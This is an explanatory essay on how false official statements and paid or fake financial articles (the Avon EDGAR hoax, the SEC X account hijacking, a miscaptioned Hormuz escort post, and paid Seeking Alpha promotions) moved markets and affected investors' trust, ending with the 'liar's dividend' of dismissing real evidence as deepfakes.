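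Between 2015 and 2026, confidence in official channels proved misplaced in three different ways. Somebody registered an invented firm on EDGAR and filed a false bid for Avon, the cosmetics company. Hijackers used the SEC's X account to announce a decision the agency had not yet made. Staff of the US energy secretary, who were authorized to use his account, reported a naval escort that never happened.

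### A bid from an invented firm

Shortly before noon on 14 May 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners filed an offer on EDGAR to buy Avon for $18.75 a share. Avon had closed at $6.67 the day before. The shares jumped from about $6.60 to $8.00, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Did Avon Finally Get an Offer -- and Is It Real?* (2015), and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading three times, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Avon shares volatile following questionable takeover offer* (2015). Avon then emailed journalists that it had received no offer, within a few hours of the filing according to Beauty Packaging (2015).

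After the denial, Avon's shares were still up 6% at $7.07, according to City AM's *Avon claims $8bn takeover offer from private equity firm PTG Partners*. Prices also did not fully return to their earlier levels after the older hoaxes at PairGain and Emulex. Fortune (2015) noted that Avon was a regular subject of takeover talk, so the fake offer may have reminded investors that a real buyer could appear.

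Traders had doubted the offer from the start. A genuine offer that was sure to go through would have lifted the shares by 181%, but they rose 20%, which implies that traders saw about an 11% chance that the offer was genuine. If they thought a genuine bid had only a 50% chance of succeeding, that estimate doubles to 22%, still below the one third of newspaper merger rumours that came true in Ahern and Sosyura's sample.

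Readers had several reasons to doubt the filing. PTG had issued no press release, and it had copied the firm's description from the Wikipedia page of TPG Capital, a real investment company with a similar name. EDGAR listed PTG as based in the British Indian Ocean Territory. According to a Reuters report carried by Fortune (2015), the territory has no civilian population, and the British Foreign Office said it has no company register. PTG had obtained its access to EDGAR on the day it filed, according to Courthouse News's summary of the SEC complaint.

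The SEC traced the filing to an internet address in Sofia, Bulgaria. Three weeks after the hoax, the SEC (2015) announced a complaint naming a Bulgarian trader, Nedko Nedev. His account held contracts for difference on Avon, which are bets on a share price that don't require owning the share. The contracts had been losing money. The SEC alleged that he sold almost half of them at the inflated price and made about $5,000 more than he otherwise would have.

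The complaint also covered two earlier hoaxes. In December 2012, a "PST Capital Group" filed a false offer for Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory on EDGAR, and in 2014 a false press release announced a bid for Tower Group International. According to CFO, a business magazine, the Rocky Mountain offer was 27% above the market price and moved the shares 4.6%, while Tower's shares rose 32%.

The Rocky Mountain figures imply a credence of 0.17, compared with 0.11 for Avon. The Avon claim was wilder and less believable, but it moved the price more than four times as far because the promised gain, D, was nearly seven times as large. Two hoaxes at different companies can't establish a rule, but they show why a forger, whose gain depends on q × D, may not bother to be plausible. Tower's 32% move shows that a forger could also do without EDGAR.

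The court froze about $2 million in two brokerage accounts at the SEC's request. In March 2016, prosecutors in New York unsealed an eight-count indictment of Nedev, and Bulgarian police arrested him (SEC, *Bulgarian Defendant in Avon Stock Manipulation Action Arrested in Criminal Case*, 2016). The civil case ended four years later, when the court ordered Nedev to pay a $470,000 penalty in a default judgment (SEC, 2020). Two trading companies agreed to pay $1 million in penalties and about $31,000 in profits and interest, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped PTG and PST from the case because they were fictitious.

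Penalties of $1.47 million on gains of $31,000 should deter anyone who thinks the chance of being caught is above about 2%. But the SEC did not bring charges over the 2012 hoax until 2015, after two more hoaxes, so anyone who got away with a first attempt could reasonably have thought the chance was low.

### Fifteen minutes in the SEC's name

By January 2024, investors had long been waiting for the SEC to decide whether to allow exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin. These funds trade like shares, so people could buy them through an ordinary brokerage account. At 4:11 p.m. on 9 January, a hijacker posted on the SEC's X account, in the name of its chair, Gary Gensler, that the agency had approved the funds.

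According to the SEC (2024), about two minutes after the false announcement the hijacker added a second post that read only "$BTC", then deleted it. At 4:26 SEC staff used Gensler's official X account to warn that somebody had taken over the agency's account and that the SEC had approved nothing. They posted the same warning on the agency's own account at 4:42. The SEC believes the hijacker lost access some time between 4:40 and 5:30.

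Control of the linked phone number was enough for the hijackers to take over the SEC's X account. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, Eric Council Jr., then a 25-year-old from Alabama, printed a fake ID and used it to persuade an employee at an AT&T shop in Huntsville to give him a replacement SIM card for that number. He put the card into a new iPhone, received the code for resetting the X password, photographed it for his accomplices and returned the iPhone for cash.

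The SEC's account normally required a second proof of identity after the password, but X had switched this off in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble logging in. It stayed off until after the hijacking. Austin Berglas of the security firm BlueVoyant told SC Media that stealing the phone number would probably not have been enough if the SEC had used an authenticator app, which generates codes on the owner's device. A code sent by text message would have gone to Council's iPhone.

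Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the Justice Department. It traded at roughly $46,000 to $47,000 that day, so it gained about 2% and then lost about 4%, ending below its starting point.

A denial should only cancel the false report, so the price's fall below its starting level needs explaining. The episode may have made traders less sure of the real approval. Suppose they had put its chance at 90%, and that a refusal would leave Bitcoin worth 20% less than an approval. The price would then have stood 2% below its value after approval, and a fully believed announcement would have closed that gap. If the denial then cut their estimate to 80%, the price would have dropped 4% from its peak, about as much as it did. These probabilities are invented, and forced sales by people who had bought with borrowed money could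 have produced the same pattern.

The SEC approved the funds the next day (Cryptonewz, 2024), so a trader who had sold because of the denial had drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct statement. The true announcement moved the price less than the false one had. On the evening of 10 January, Bitcoin was only about 1% higher than a day earlier. It came close to $49,000 on 11 January, when the funds began trading, and was below $43,000 the day after.

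Bitcoin commonly moves by about 3% in a day, so a 1% rise over a day can't be distinguished from ordinary trading. It typically moves by about 0.3% in 15 minutes, so the 2% jump after the fake stands out clearly. Dividing the false jump by the true one therefore can't give an estimate of credence, although it could for the tariff headline. Most of the value of approval was already in the price on both days, and the false report had raised hopes and doubts in between.

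Council's accomplices paid him in Bitcoin. He admitted receiving about $50,000 for SIM swaps. If all of that was for the SEC job, the accomplices would have needed to hold about $2.5 million of Bitcoin to recover the fee from a 2% price rise. The police arrested him in October 2024, and he pleaded guilty the following February. In May 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and three years of supervised release and ordered him to forfeit the $50,000.

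Two days after the hijacking, Senators Wyden and Lummis (2024) asked the SEC's inspector general to investigate. The SEC now uses the second login step on every social media account that offers it. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2026) commissioned the firm Sikich to review the agency's wider information security programme for the 2025 financial year. The review found improvement since 2024 but did not rate the programme "effective", and recommendations from earlier years were still outstanding.

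### A wrong caption on the energy secretary's account

In March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and Iran had all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. On Tuesday 10 March the X account of Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, posted a video. According to its caption, the US Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the strait. If tankers could sail under escort, the shortage would ease, so the price of oil dropped steeply.

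Wright's department deleted the post after roughly ten minutes, according to the Independent, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, or after about 25, according to the market news site investingLive (2026). Fox News's Jennifer Griffin, citing military sources, reported that the post was untrue, and an American official told Politico the same before the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, denied the claim publicly. She had done so by 3:01 p.m. New York time, when Bloomberg published *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026).

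News reports put the fall in American crude at 12%, 14% or 19%. All three are correct, because each compares Monday's settlement price, the official price at the end of trading, with the price at a different moment on Tuesday.

| Price of West Texas Intermediate, the American benchmark | Dollars a barrel | Change from Monday's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's settlement | just under 95 | |
| Low in early Asian trading on Tuesday | 84.43 | −11% |
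| 11 p.m. Monday in New York (Tuesday morning in Singapore) | 88.78 | −6% |
| 1:40 p.m. Tuesday | about 81 | −14% |
| Lowest point on Tuesday afternoon | 76.73 | −19% |
| After the deletion and denials | above 85 | about −10% |
| Tuesday's settlement | 83.45 | −12% |

The overnight prices come from Argus Media's *Crude futures drop below $90/bl* (2026), and the 1:40 p.m. price comes from a second Argus report, *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). The low and the rebound come from Oninvest's *WTI crude oil down 19%, Brent below $82* (2026), and the settlement price comes from The Independent.

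None of the three percentages measures the effect of the post, because oil had already been falling for hours. President Trump had suggested on Monday that the war was practically over. On Tuesday the G7 governments asked the International Energy Agency to prepare to release emergency stocks, which was already pushing prices down, according to World Oil's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* (2026).

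The rebound allows a better estimate. If the price after the denials, about $85, is roughly what oil would have cost without the post, then the post lowered the price by about 10%, from $85 to $76.73. Brent, the international benchmark, hit $81.16 and recovered to above $90, which also implies a fall of about 10%. The other half of the 19% came from the rest of the day's news. The estimate assumes that nothing else moved the market in that time, and that traders learned nothing new about future escorts from the denials.

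A move of this size stands out even in that turbulent week, since even if oil had been varying by 15% a day, it would have varied by only about 2% in 25 minutes. The later drift from above $85 to $83.45 is small enough to be ordinary trading, so there is no sign that the false report had a lasting effect on the price.

Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, wrote that the post cost oil markets $84 million in ten minutes. That figure is the fall in value of a single exchange-traded fund, not of the whole oil market. Like the $2.4 trillion figure for the tariff headline, it does not measure traders' losses.

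The Energy Department said its staff had miscaptioned the video. The clip showed Wright speaking in Colorado the day before. He had mentioned a tanker passing through the strait but no naval escort, according to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site that drew partly on Politico. On Thursday Wright told Fox News he took "full ownership" and would approve the department's posts himself, NOTUS reported in *Chris Wright Says He’ll Personally Review All DOE Communications*. At a House hearing in April he said he had not posted the video himself and called it an "honest mistake", according to Tamborrino (2026), in *Wright addresses Iran post, NRC independence*.

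Traders had evidence against Wright's post before anybody denied it. Earlier that Tuesday General Dan Caine, the country's most senior military officer, had told a Pentagon briefing that the armed forces were only starting to assess whether escorts were feasible. Traders also had reason to discount good news from the administration, which badly wanted cheaper oil. Leavitt's denial was easy to believe because it pushed the price up, against the administration's interest. Yet Bloomberg was among the outlets that first reported the escort as fact based on Wright's post, according to Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker*.

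In a letter published on 14 April, Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, asked Wright where the claim came from (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2026). The inquiries into suspicious trading concern other days. Senators wrote to the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, about trades made just before Trump's announcements on 23 March and 7 April (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that an official at the commission had made its analysts withdraw a formal referral over the 23 March trades, according to Anadolu's *US market regulator appointee halted probe into oil trading* (2026). In those cases traders may have known in advance of genuine announcements, so verifying the announcements would not have protected anybody.

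### What identity checks can catch

The SEC has since changed how people log in to EDGAR. Under the old system, several people could share one set of access codes and there was no second login step, according to the *EDGAR Next Final Rule Summary* by the filing agent DFIN. The SEC's September 2024 rule, *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management*, sets out the new system, called EDGAR Next. Each filer must name administrators for its account. Everybody who acts for the filer needs a personal login from Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, which requires a second proof of identity. An administrator from outside the company needs a notarised power of attorney. Once a year, the filer must confirm that everybody on its account still has permission.

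Filers had to comply with EDGAR Next by 15 September 2025, according to the SEC's *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now* (2025). Those who missed the deadline could still enrol until 19 December but could not file before doing so (SEC, 2025).

These rules would make it much harder to do to a company's EDGAR account what Council's accomplices did to the SEC's X account. A thief who obtains the old codes can no longer file false earnings under a real company's name. The rules offer less protection against another fake bidder like PTG. The SEC would know which login had sent the filing, which would help investigators, but somebody who sets up a firm to lie can also appoint its administrator. The rules don't require a bidder to prove that it has $8 billion. A notary also has to rely on documents, which can be forged, as the ID shown to the AT&T employee was.

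A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check, would have stopped the Avon hoaxer from posing as TPG Capital, provided that whoever issued the keys had checked which applicant was really TPG. But he could still have signed as PTG, and readers who confirmed that the filing came from PTG would still have had to find out who PTG was.

Signing posts could have exposed the false one on the SEC's X account, depending on where the key was kept. If X had signed every post automatically for whoever was logged in, the hijacker's post would have carried a valid signature. If the key had been on a separate device in the press office, the false post would have had no valid signature, but traders would still have had to notice this and act on it within seconds.

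Traders could already have checked the announcement. The SEC publishes its decisions on its own website first and uses social media only to draw attention to them, so anyone who looked at the website at 4:12 p.m. would have found no approval. Bitcoin still rose. Some buyers may not have known the rule, and others may have decided that waiting to check would mean missing the gain.

A signature would not have helped with the Hormuz post, because people with permission to use the account posted it there. A signature would have confirmed the source and might have made traders more confident in a false report. Wright has promised to approve posts himself, which would check their content. That would probably have worked here, since he knew what he had said in Colorado, but it would not catch a false statement that he believed.

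## Paid-for articles on Seeking Alpha and the reaction to genuine news

From 2011, promoters secretly paid writers to publish hundreds of articles on investing websites that flattered small companies. Most appeared on Seeking Alpha, a site where independent contributors analyse shares. Journalists exposed the scheme in early 2014. Genuine articles kept appearing on the same sites, so economists could compare how investors reacted to them before and after the exposure, to see whether investors had come to trust them less. A false headline that moves prices for half an hour leaves too little evidence for such a comparison.

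### How the scheme worked

Seeking Alpha pays contributors partly by readership and lets them write under pseudonyms. They may praise shares they own if they disclose the holding. American law requires anyone a company pays to publicise its shares to disclose the payment.

A public relations firm offered Rick Pearson, a regular Seeking Alpha contributor, a fee to write promotional articles. Pearson went undercover instead, collected more than a hundred paid articles by other authors and gave them to the SEC. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) describe his investigation in *Fake News* and base their study on the articles he found.

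Galena Biopharma, a drug company, illustrates what a client could gain from paid articles. Its shares rose from about $2 in the summer of 2013 to more than $7 in January 2014, while paid articles about it kept appearing. Galena sold $32.6 million of new shares in September, and seven insiders sold more than $16 million of their own shares early in 2014. The price fell steeply when news of the insiders' sales broke in late January. On 5 February, with the shares at $4.22, a contributor named John Mylant published one more paid article recommending them. Several journalists exposed the promotion in February and March, and on 17 March Galena disclosed that the SEC was investigating. The company later paid a $200,000 fine and its former chief executive more than $1.3 million, according to Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha*.

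In April 2017 the SEC charged 27 firms and people over schemes of this kind. According to the SEC's *Payments for Bullish Articles on Stocks Must Be Disclosed to Investors* (2017), more than 250 articles falsely stated that the company had not paid the writer. One writer used at least nine pseudonyms, including an invented fund manager with almost 20 years' experience. Others called themselves Trading Maven or Wonderful Wizard, as domain-b's *US SEC announces crackdown on alleged stock promotion schemes* (2017) reported. Seventeen defendants settled for between about $2,200 and nearly $3 million. The SEC took the other ten to court, including Mylant, according to its *Lidingo Holdings, LLC, et al., CSIR Group, LLC, et al* (2017).

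These articles were fake in the sense that their writers hid that they were paid. The law firm Shearman, in *SEC Files Enforcement Actions Against Multiple Defendants In “Trolling-Type” Scheme* (2017), noted that the SEC did not accuse the writers of misstating anything about the companies, only of hiding the payments. Kogan and colleagues also classify articles as fake based on hidden payment and intent to deceive, since a claim that its author disbelieves may later come true. Some articles were also plainly false. In September 2013, one praised a new drug delivery method at Biozone, which had abandoned its development in mid-2012, according to a later SEC complaint.

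Readers needed to know who had paid for an article, and proof of authorship would have done little to help them. Mylant published under his own name, so his article was authentic, and Seeking Alpha says it knows who its pseudonymous contributors are.

### What the paid articles did to trading and prices

Kogan and colleagues combined Pearson's 111 articles with 60 that the SEC had identified and Seeking Alpha had taken down, for a total of 171 articles by 20 authors about 47 companies. They dropped another 87 because the companies' shares traded over the counter instead of on an exchange. For comparison they used 334 articles by the same authors that nobody seems to have paid for, and more than 350,000 articles from Seeking Alpha and a rival site, Motley Fool.

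The study measured trading on the day of an article and the two days after it, relative to the share's usual volume over several earlier months. It allowed for recent company filings, press releases and the previous day's trading. Trading was about 46% higher around an ordinary article than on days without one, and at least a further 50% higher around a paid article. Trading in Biozone rose from roughly 1,100 shares the day before the article to more than 4.5 million the day after.

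Some of the extra 50% probably reflects company size. The promoters' clients were small, and both paid and ordinary articles moved trading much more in small companies than in large ones. The regressions let the effect of a paid article vary with company size but assumed that an ordinary article had the same effect at every size, so a genuine article about a tiny company would also have appeared to have an unusually large effect.

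Prices moved more slowly than volume. The introduction to *Fake News* reports that shares in the smallest companies rose by an average of 8% over the six months after a paid article, then fell to 2.5% below their starting price within a year. But the paper's detailed results show a peak of 13% after about 60 trading days and a final loss of 5%. In both cases, prices stayed too high for months. Shares in the somewhat larger companies that paid for articles fell from the start. No large company was among the promoters' known clients.

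After the AP hoax, by contrast, prices recovered within minutes of the first denial. The difference may be partly that exposing a fake about a tiny company earns so little. Suppose a trader works out that a share is priced 13% above its true value and manages to borrow and sell $400,000 of it. If the price falls to its true value, the trader can buy the shares back for a gain of about $46,000. The trader must use that gain to pay for the investigation and for borrowing the shares for several months, and the promoters may push the price higher in the meantime.

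The companies issued more press releases and regulatory filings in the weeks when paid articles appeared, and insiders traded in ways that would profit from a temporary rise in the share price. The companies' results then worsened. Some of the price rise may therefore have come from the press releases, and some of the fall from bad earnings.

To look beyond the 171 articles they knew were paid for, Kogan and colleagues used software that scores writing for signs of deception, such as avoiding the word "I". The paid articles averaged 19 on a scale where 100 is the most authentic, compared with 33 for the same writers' other work. The researchers converted each article's score into a probability that it was fake, and labelled it fake if that probability was above 20%. Among articles whose status they knew, this rule labelled 18 as fake, 17 of them correctly, but missed the other 154 paid articles.

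By this method, an estimated 2.8% of all articles on Seeking Alpha were fake. Small companies' share prices rose by about 5% in the six months after a probable fake and then fell back, while large companies' prices did not react. However, the researchers estimated that the flagged articles had on average only a 45% chance of being fake, so more than half were probably genuine, which would shrink any measured effect.

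### After the exposure

To find out whether the scandal damaged trust in genuine articles, Kogan and colleagues treated the exposure itself as the event. This design does not depend on knowing which articles were fake. They compared August 2013 to January 2014 with April to September 2014 and left out the two months in which the exposés appeared. Their equation, apart from the controls, is

log V = α + β₁ × (A × P) + β₂ × A + β₃ × P

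V is trading volume over three days, relative to normal. A is 1 if an article about the company appeared on the first of those days and 0 if not, and P is 1 after the exposure and 0 before. β₂ measures the extra trading that came with an article before the exposure, and β₃ measures how trading changed after it on days without articles. β₁ measures how the response to articles changed after the exposure, so a loss of trust should make it negative.

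Trading without articles fell by about 16%, for whatever reason. The response to articles fell further.

| Kind of news | Change in the trading response after the exposure |
|---|---|
| All articles on Seeking Alpha and Motley Fool | −4% to −7%, depending on the controls |
| Articles about the smallest companies | −30% |
| Articles about mid-sized companies | −7% |
| Articles about the largest companies | −11% |
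| Motley Fool articles | −28% |
| Company filings with the SEC | +0.2%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Press releases | −0.3%, indistinguishable from zero |
| *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Times* articles | +0.6%, indistinguishable from zero |

*Percentages converted from the logarithmic estimates of Kogan and colleagues (2019).*

Before the exposure, shares in the smallest companies traded about 3.4 times as much on days with an article as on days without one. Afterward, they traded about 2.4 times as much. People also traded less on articles about the largest companies, which had not paid for any of the known fakes. Theory predicts this spillover when readers can't tell good reports from bad, and readers here apparently couldn't. Comments under the paid articles contained "fake" or "fraud" no more often than comments elsewhere, and "wrong" or "not right" less often. Once the scandal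 broke, "fake" and "fraud" became slightly more common under articles of every kind.

Doubt did not spread to newspapers, filings or press releases. Investors may have judged those sources safe, or the people who trade on press releases may not be the ones who read Seeking Alpha, and the data fit both explanations.

The Motley Fool result is weaker evidence than it appears. Kogan and colleagues treat the site as uninvolved, but Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market?* (2018) lists it among the sites that carried the roughly 450 articles in the SEC's 2017 cases. Readers in 2014 could not have learned that from the SEC, so their doubts may still have spread from Seeking Alpha. But doubts that spread from one site to another should be weaker at the second, and the fall at Motley Fool was several times the average for the two sites together. Motley Fool also merged its network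 of outside bloggers into its main site in 2014, which may have changed both its articles and its audience. Price volatility after its articles did not fall measurably.

The trading response to articles fell by about 6% for shares with many private investors and 3% for the rest, and neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 2019 paper also wrongly gives these falls as 30% and 9.5%. Those figures describe the general decline in trading across all days, with or without articles.

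The estimates use data from 1.4 million company-days but cover only one scandal. The comparison with newspapers and filings makes it unlikely that a market-wide change explains the result, but it cannot rule out some other change in spring 2014 that affected only these websites. The estimates are also six-month averages, so they do not show when trust returned, if it did.

The published version of *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) reports that trading volume for small companies fell by 23.5%. The 2019 version gave a logarithmic fall of 35%, which corresponds to an ordinary fall of 30%. The published estimate is lower by a third if it is also logarithmic and by a fifth if it is not. Price volatility for small companies fell by 1.3%. The main conclusion is unchanged: private investors traded less on all news from these sites, including legitimate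 news. The published version also still reports that fraudulent stories raised trading and prices.

### The same episode, a different answer

In *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, Clarke, Chen and colleagues (2020) also studied paid articles on Seeking Alpha, using the SEC's 2017 cases. They disagreed with Kogan and colleagues about trading and prices. Trading rose less after a fake article than after a legitimate one, and prices also reacted less. Clarke and colleagues concluded that the market appears to price fake news correctly.

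The studies by Clarke and colleagues and by Kogan and colleagues agree that fake articles attracted readers and that commenters could not spot them. According to Advisor Perspectives, a 2018 draft of the Clarke paper reported that fake articles drew about 82% more page views than the control sample and that Seeking Alpha's editors rated their quality as highly as that of genuine ones. The published version concluded that the editors had a modest ability to detect fakes, and that machine-learning programs could detect them well from the language alone. Kogan and colleagues used a simpler program, which missed nine in ten fakes because they had set it to avoid labeling genuine articles as fake.

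The conclusion about prices also changed between versions. The 2018 draft found no statistically significant difference between the price reactions to fake articles and to a matched control sample. Equal reactions could mean that investors believed fake and genuine articles equally, though Advisor Perspectives took the result to mean that they had disregarded the fakes. Only the published finding, a smaller reaction to fakes, suggests that investors could partly tell the two apart, as traders could with merger rumours. Even that smaller reaction may have been too large, because an article with no information in it should not move prices.

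Different comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement over trading volume. Kogan and colleagues compared paid articles about small companies with ordinary articles about companies of every size, while Clarke and colleagues used a matched control sample. If Clarke and colleagues matched small companies with small companies, they removed most of the effect of size, and the extra 50% in volume could easily shrink or turn negative.

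The two samples may also contain different companies. The average company in the Clarke sample was worth $41.3 million. Kogan and colleagues give an average of $7.4 million, but that cannot be right. Galena alone was worth about $350 million in July 2013, which would bring the average across their 47 companies to $7.4 million even if the other 46 were worthless. So the companies in their sample may be no smaller than those in the Clarke sample, but their sample did mix articles from Pearson's private investigation with articles from the SEC's.

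The length of the window also matters for prices. Suppose the abnormal return on a tiny company's shares has a standard deviation of 4% a day. Over 60 trading days, the standard deviation would be about 31% for one company and about 4.5% for the average of 47 such companies. Over six months, it would be 6.5% for that average. A 13% rise in 60 days would be hard to attribute to chance, but an 8% rise in six months could plausibly be chance. Kogan and colleagues do report statistically significant results for the smallest companies. But the dozen or so articles about Galena cover overlapping months of the same share price, so they are not independent tests.

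Researchers at Cornell University found signs that investors were already wary of anonymous share research before the scandal, Institutional Investor reported. If so, investors did not fully trust such articles in 2013 and trusted them even less in 2014. That would explain how they could discount fake articles before the scandal and how the scandal could still affect other articles afterwards, although it would not explain a 13% rise.

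### False stories by outsiders, and the companies they choose

Galena's managers paid for favourable articles because they wanted a higher share price, but outsiders who spread false stories have other motives. For *Does fake news impact stock returns?* (2023), Arcuri, Gandolfi and Russo collected 149 false stories about 77 listed companies from 2007 to 2019, mainly from the fact-checking websites Snopes, PolitiFact and Italy's Pagella Politica. They excluded stories that coincided with earnings announcements or other major news. Of the 149 stories, 111 were negative, 25 positive and 13 neutral.

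Negative stories lowered share prices in the short term, while positive and neutral ones had no clear effect. Whether a story started on social media or in traditional outlets made no significant difference. The companies were much larger than those in the Seeking Alpha cases, with an average value that grew from $63 billion to $101 billion over the period. Large companies can therefore be affected too, even though Kogan and colleagues found no effect on them.

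Investors may react more to bad news, but the difference in sample size alone could produce the contrast. If a share's abnormal return normally varies by 2% a day, an average over 111 negative stories can reveal an effect of about 0.4%, while an average over 25 positive stories can reveal only effects above about 0.8%. A positive effect of 0.5% would have gone unnoticed, though it would add $500 million to the value of a $100 billion company.

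In *The ripple effect*, Fedorova, Ledyaeva and Stepanov (2026) used machine learning to assemble a much larger set of fake news. They classified each item's tone with a language model adapted to finance, then related the amount of such news to short-term returns. Negative fake news had a significant effect, which was stronger for shares that are hard to trade and in uncertain times. The effect of negative news agrees with Arcuri and colleagues, and the stronger effect on hard-to-trade shares fits the concentration in small companies that Kogan and colleagues found.

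Cause and effect are hard to separate in a study of this kind, because falling prices can attract false stories. *Strategic bot activity in financial social media* (2026) examined automated Twitter accounts that posted about American shares from 2019 to 2022. The accounts concentrated on shares that were already doing badly, largely regardless of company size, and became more active after days of heavy selling. Because of this pattern, negative posts and low returns would occur together even if nobody traded on the posts.

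Forgers seem to prefer companies that outsiders find hard to understand. Liu and Moss (2022), in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, used the method of Kogan and colleagues to identify probable fakes among 125,475 Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018. Companies that published forecasts more often and wrote more readable annual reports attracted fewer of them. When a fake did appear about such a company, trading and volatility mostly reacted less. Forgers can expect to gain less from these companies because clear accounts make articles easier to check, so investors stop believing a fake sooner and the forger has less time to sell.

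The timing of the articles fits the same explanation. The number of probable fakes peaked the day before a company announced its earnings and returned to normal within two days of the announcement. Genuine articles peaked the day after and stayed frequent for eight days. Liu and Moss argue that the coming announcement attracts readers, and that the published figures then make false claims easy to refute. In Galena's case, another contributor rebutted a paid article by linking to the company's financial statements, and the shares then fell 20%.

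The classification method may exaggerate this pattern. The software treats references to time as a sign of honesty, and articles written just after an earnings report are likely to contain many, so they might score as genuine whoever wrote them. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*, a summary of the study as published in December 2024, reports that 57% of the fake articles discussed accounting matters, compared with 88% of the genuine ones.

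Liu and Moss also describe an attack on a company by people who had bet against its shares. In 2018 an author calling himself Rota Fortunae claimed on Seeking Alpha that Farmland Partners, a property company, might have made up 310% of its 2017 earnings and was at risk of insolvency. The shares fell by about 40%. If insolvency would have wiped out the shareholders, the drop implies that traders thought the claim had about a 40% chance of being true. Farmland sued and, Liu and Moss report, won after three years. The author stayed anonymous for almost two of those years, so his own reputation was not at risk during that time.

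### Only the fakes that somebody caught

Researchers can study only the fakes that someone has identified, so the way those fakes were found affects the results. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC has more reason to pursue an article that moved the price than one that nobody noticed. Pearson's contacts led him mainly to two public relations firms that specialised in healthcare, which helps explain why 81% of the paid articles concerned that industry. Fact-checkers probably pick stories that many people have seen, and those tend to be about famous companies.

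The resulting error can be large. Suppose 1,000 fake articles appear, of which 100 raise a share price by 20% and 900 have no effect. The average effect is 2%. If investigators catch half of the successful fakes but only 2% of the others, their sample will contain 50 successful fakes and 18 unsuccessful ones, with an average effect of 14.7%.

The measured speed of reversal comes only from promotions that were eventually exposed, so selection can also hide damage. A promoter who is never exposed may keep a price too high for longer than Galena's did, and researchers may even be counting that promoter's articles as genuine in their comparison groups.

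Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing events before they know which ones are false. Esade's *Crowd wisdom or rumour mill?* describes a study by Redigolo and co-authors of how social media affected share prices after merger rumours, most of which never came true. Thomas Renault studied sudden bursts of Twitter posts about very small companies traded over the counter, the kind that Kogan and colleagues had to leave out. LeCompte's *Pump-and-Dump via Twitter* reports that the shares rose by 6.5% on the day of a burst, compared with similar companies, and gave back 2.5% over the next five days. These designs capture both successes and failures, but a researcher can't tell which posts were deliberate lies, so a partial reversal could come from a mixture of fraud and honest enthusiasm.

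The before-and-after comparison of 2014 has less of this problem because it covers all articles. Its weakness is that the scandal was unusual. Fakes that never became public cannot have caused a spillover, and a small fraud that made few headlines might not have caused one either.

### Lost information or less noise

Kogan and colleagues (2023) interpret the drop in trading on genuine articles as damage. They argue that trust among a site's users is a kind of social capital. When fraud destroys it, the site spreads less information, and small, opaque companies suffer most because investors have few other sources about them. In the simplest model, credence q has fallen for honest authors too, so a good article about a neglected company moves its price less than it should.

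But losing some of that trading may have been good for investors. If people had been buying shares because of paid articles and overpaying by up to 13%, a little suspicion would have saved them money. In the 2019 paper, an article about one of the smallest companies added 1.8 to the study's measure of volatility before the exposure and 0.6 afterwards, a drop of two thirds. That could mean prices were absorbing less news, or that they were reacting less to false claims.

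The estimated share of fakes gives a rough idea of how much suspicion was justified. If 2.8% of articles were fake and readers had previously believed them all, learning the truth should have cut their response by about 2.8%. The average fall was somewhat larger, at 4% to 7%. The fall for small companies, between a fifth and a third, would be justified only if about a quarter of the articles about them were fake. This comparison is loose, because trading volume need not change in proportion to belief, and fakes were surely more common among articles about small companies than overall.

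The direction of later price movements would separate the two readings better. If readers had become too suspicious, prices would have moved too little when a genuine article appeared, then kept drifting the same way as other evidence confirmed it. If they had merely stopped falling for promotions, fewer of the initial moves would have reversed. Kogan and colleagues could not test this on the full set of articles, because they measured only the size of price movements and had no reliable way to tell whether an article was good or bad news for the company.

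Their results suggest that readers became more doubtful of some articles than others. Trading fell less around articles that discussed earnings, which readers can check, and around articles by authors with many followers or a long record. They estimate that trading around an article by a first-time author fell by about 38% after the exposure, compared with 17% for an author with 100 earlier articles and 3% for one with 1,000. All three figures include the general decline in trading that year, but the differences between them do not. Promoters could invent a new pseudonym in minutes but not a record of 1,000 articles, so readers had good reason to be more suspicious of newcomers, though this also hurt honest ones.

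## Dismissing true evidence as fake

After journalists exposed the Seeking Alpha scheme, investors also traded less on articles by honest writers. Anyone embarrassed by genuine evidence can exploit the same kind of doubt by calling the evidence a forgery. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". They were writing about deepfakes, recordings in which software makes people appear to do or say things they never did. They argued that once the public knows convincing deepfakes exist, it will more readily believe someone who denies a real recording.

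Calling evidence fake can help someone even if it doesn't persuade the people in charge. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial for war crimes who claims that somebody cloned his voice. The judges may eventually reject the claim, but in the meantime both sides have to hire experts and the trial takes longer. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers made a similar argument while defending the company in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, telling a California court that recorded remarks by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge called this "deeply troubling". In *«Είναι AI»*, Βλαχάκης (2026) reports the Tesla case as one of several in which people dismissed genuine videos as AI-made.

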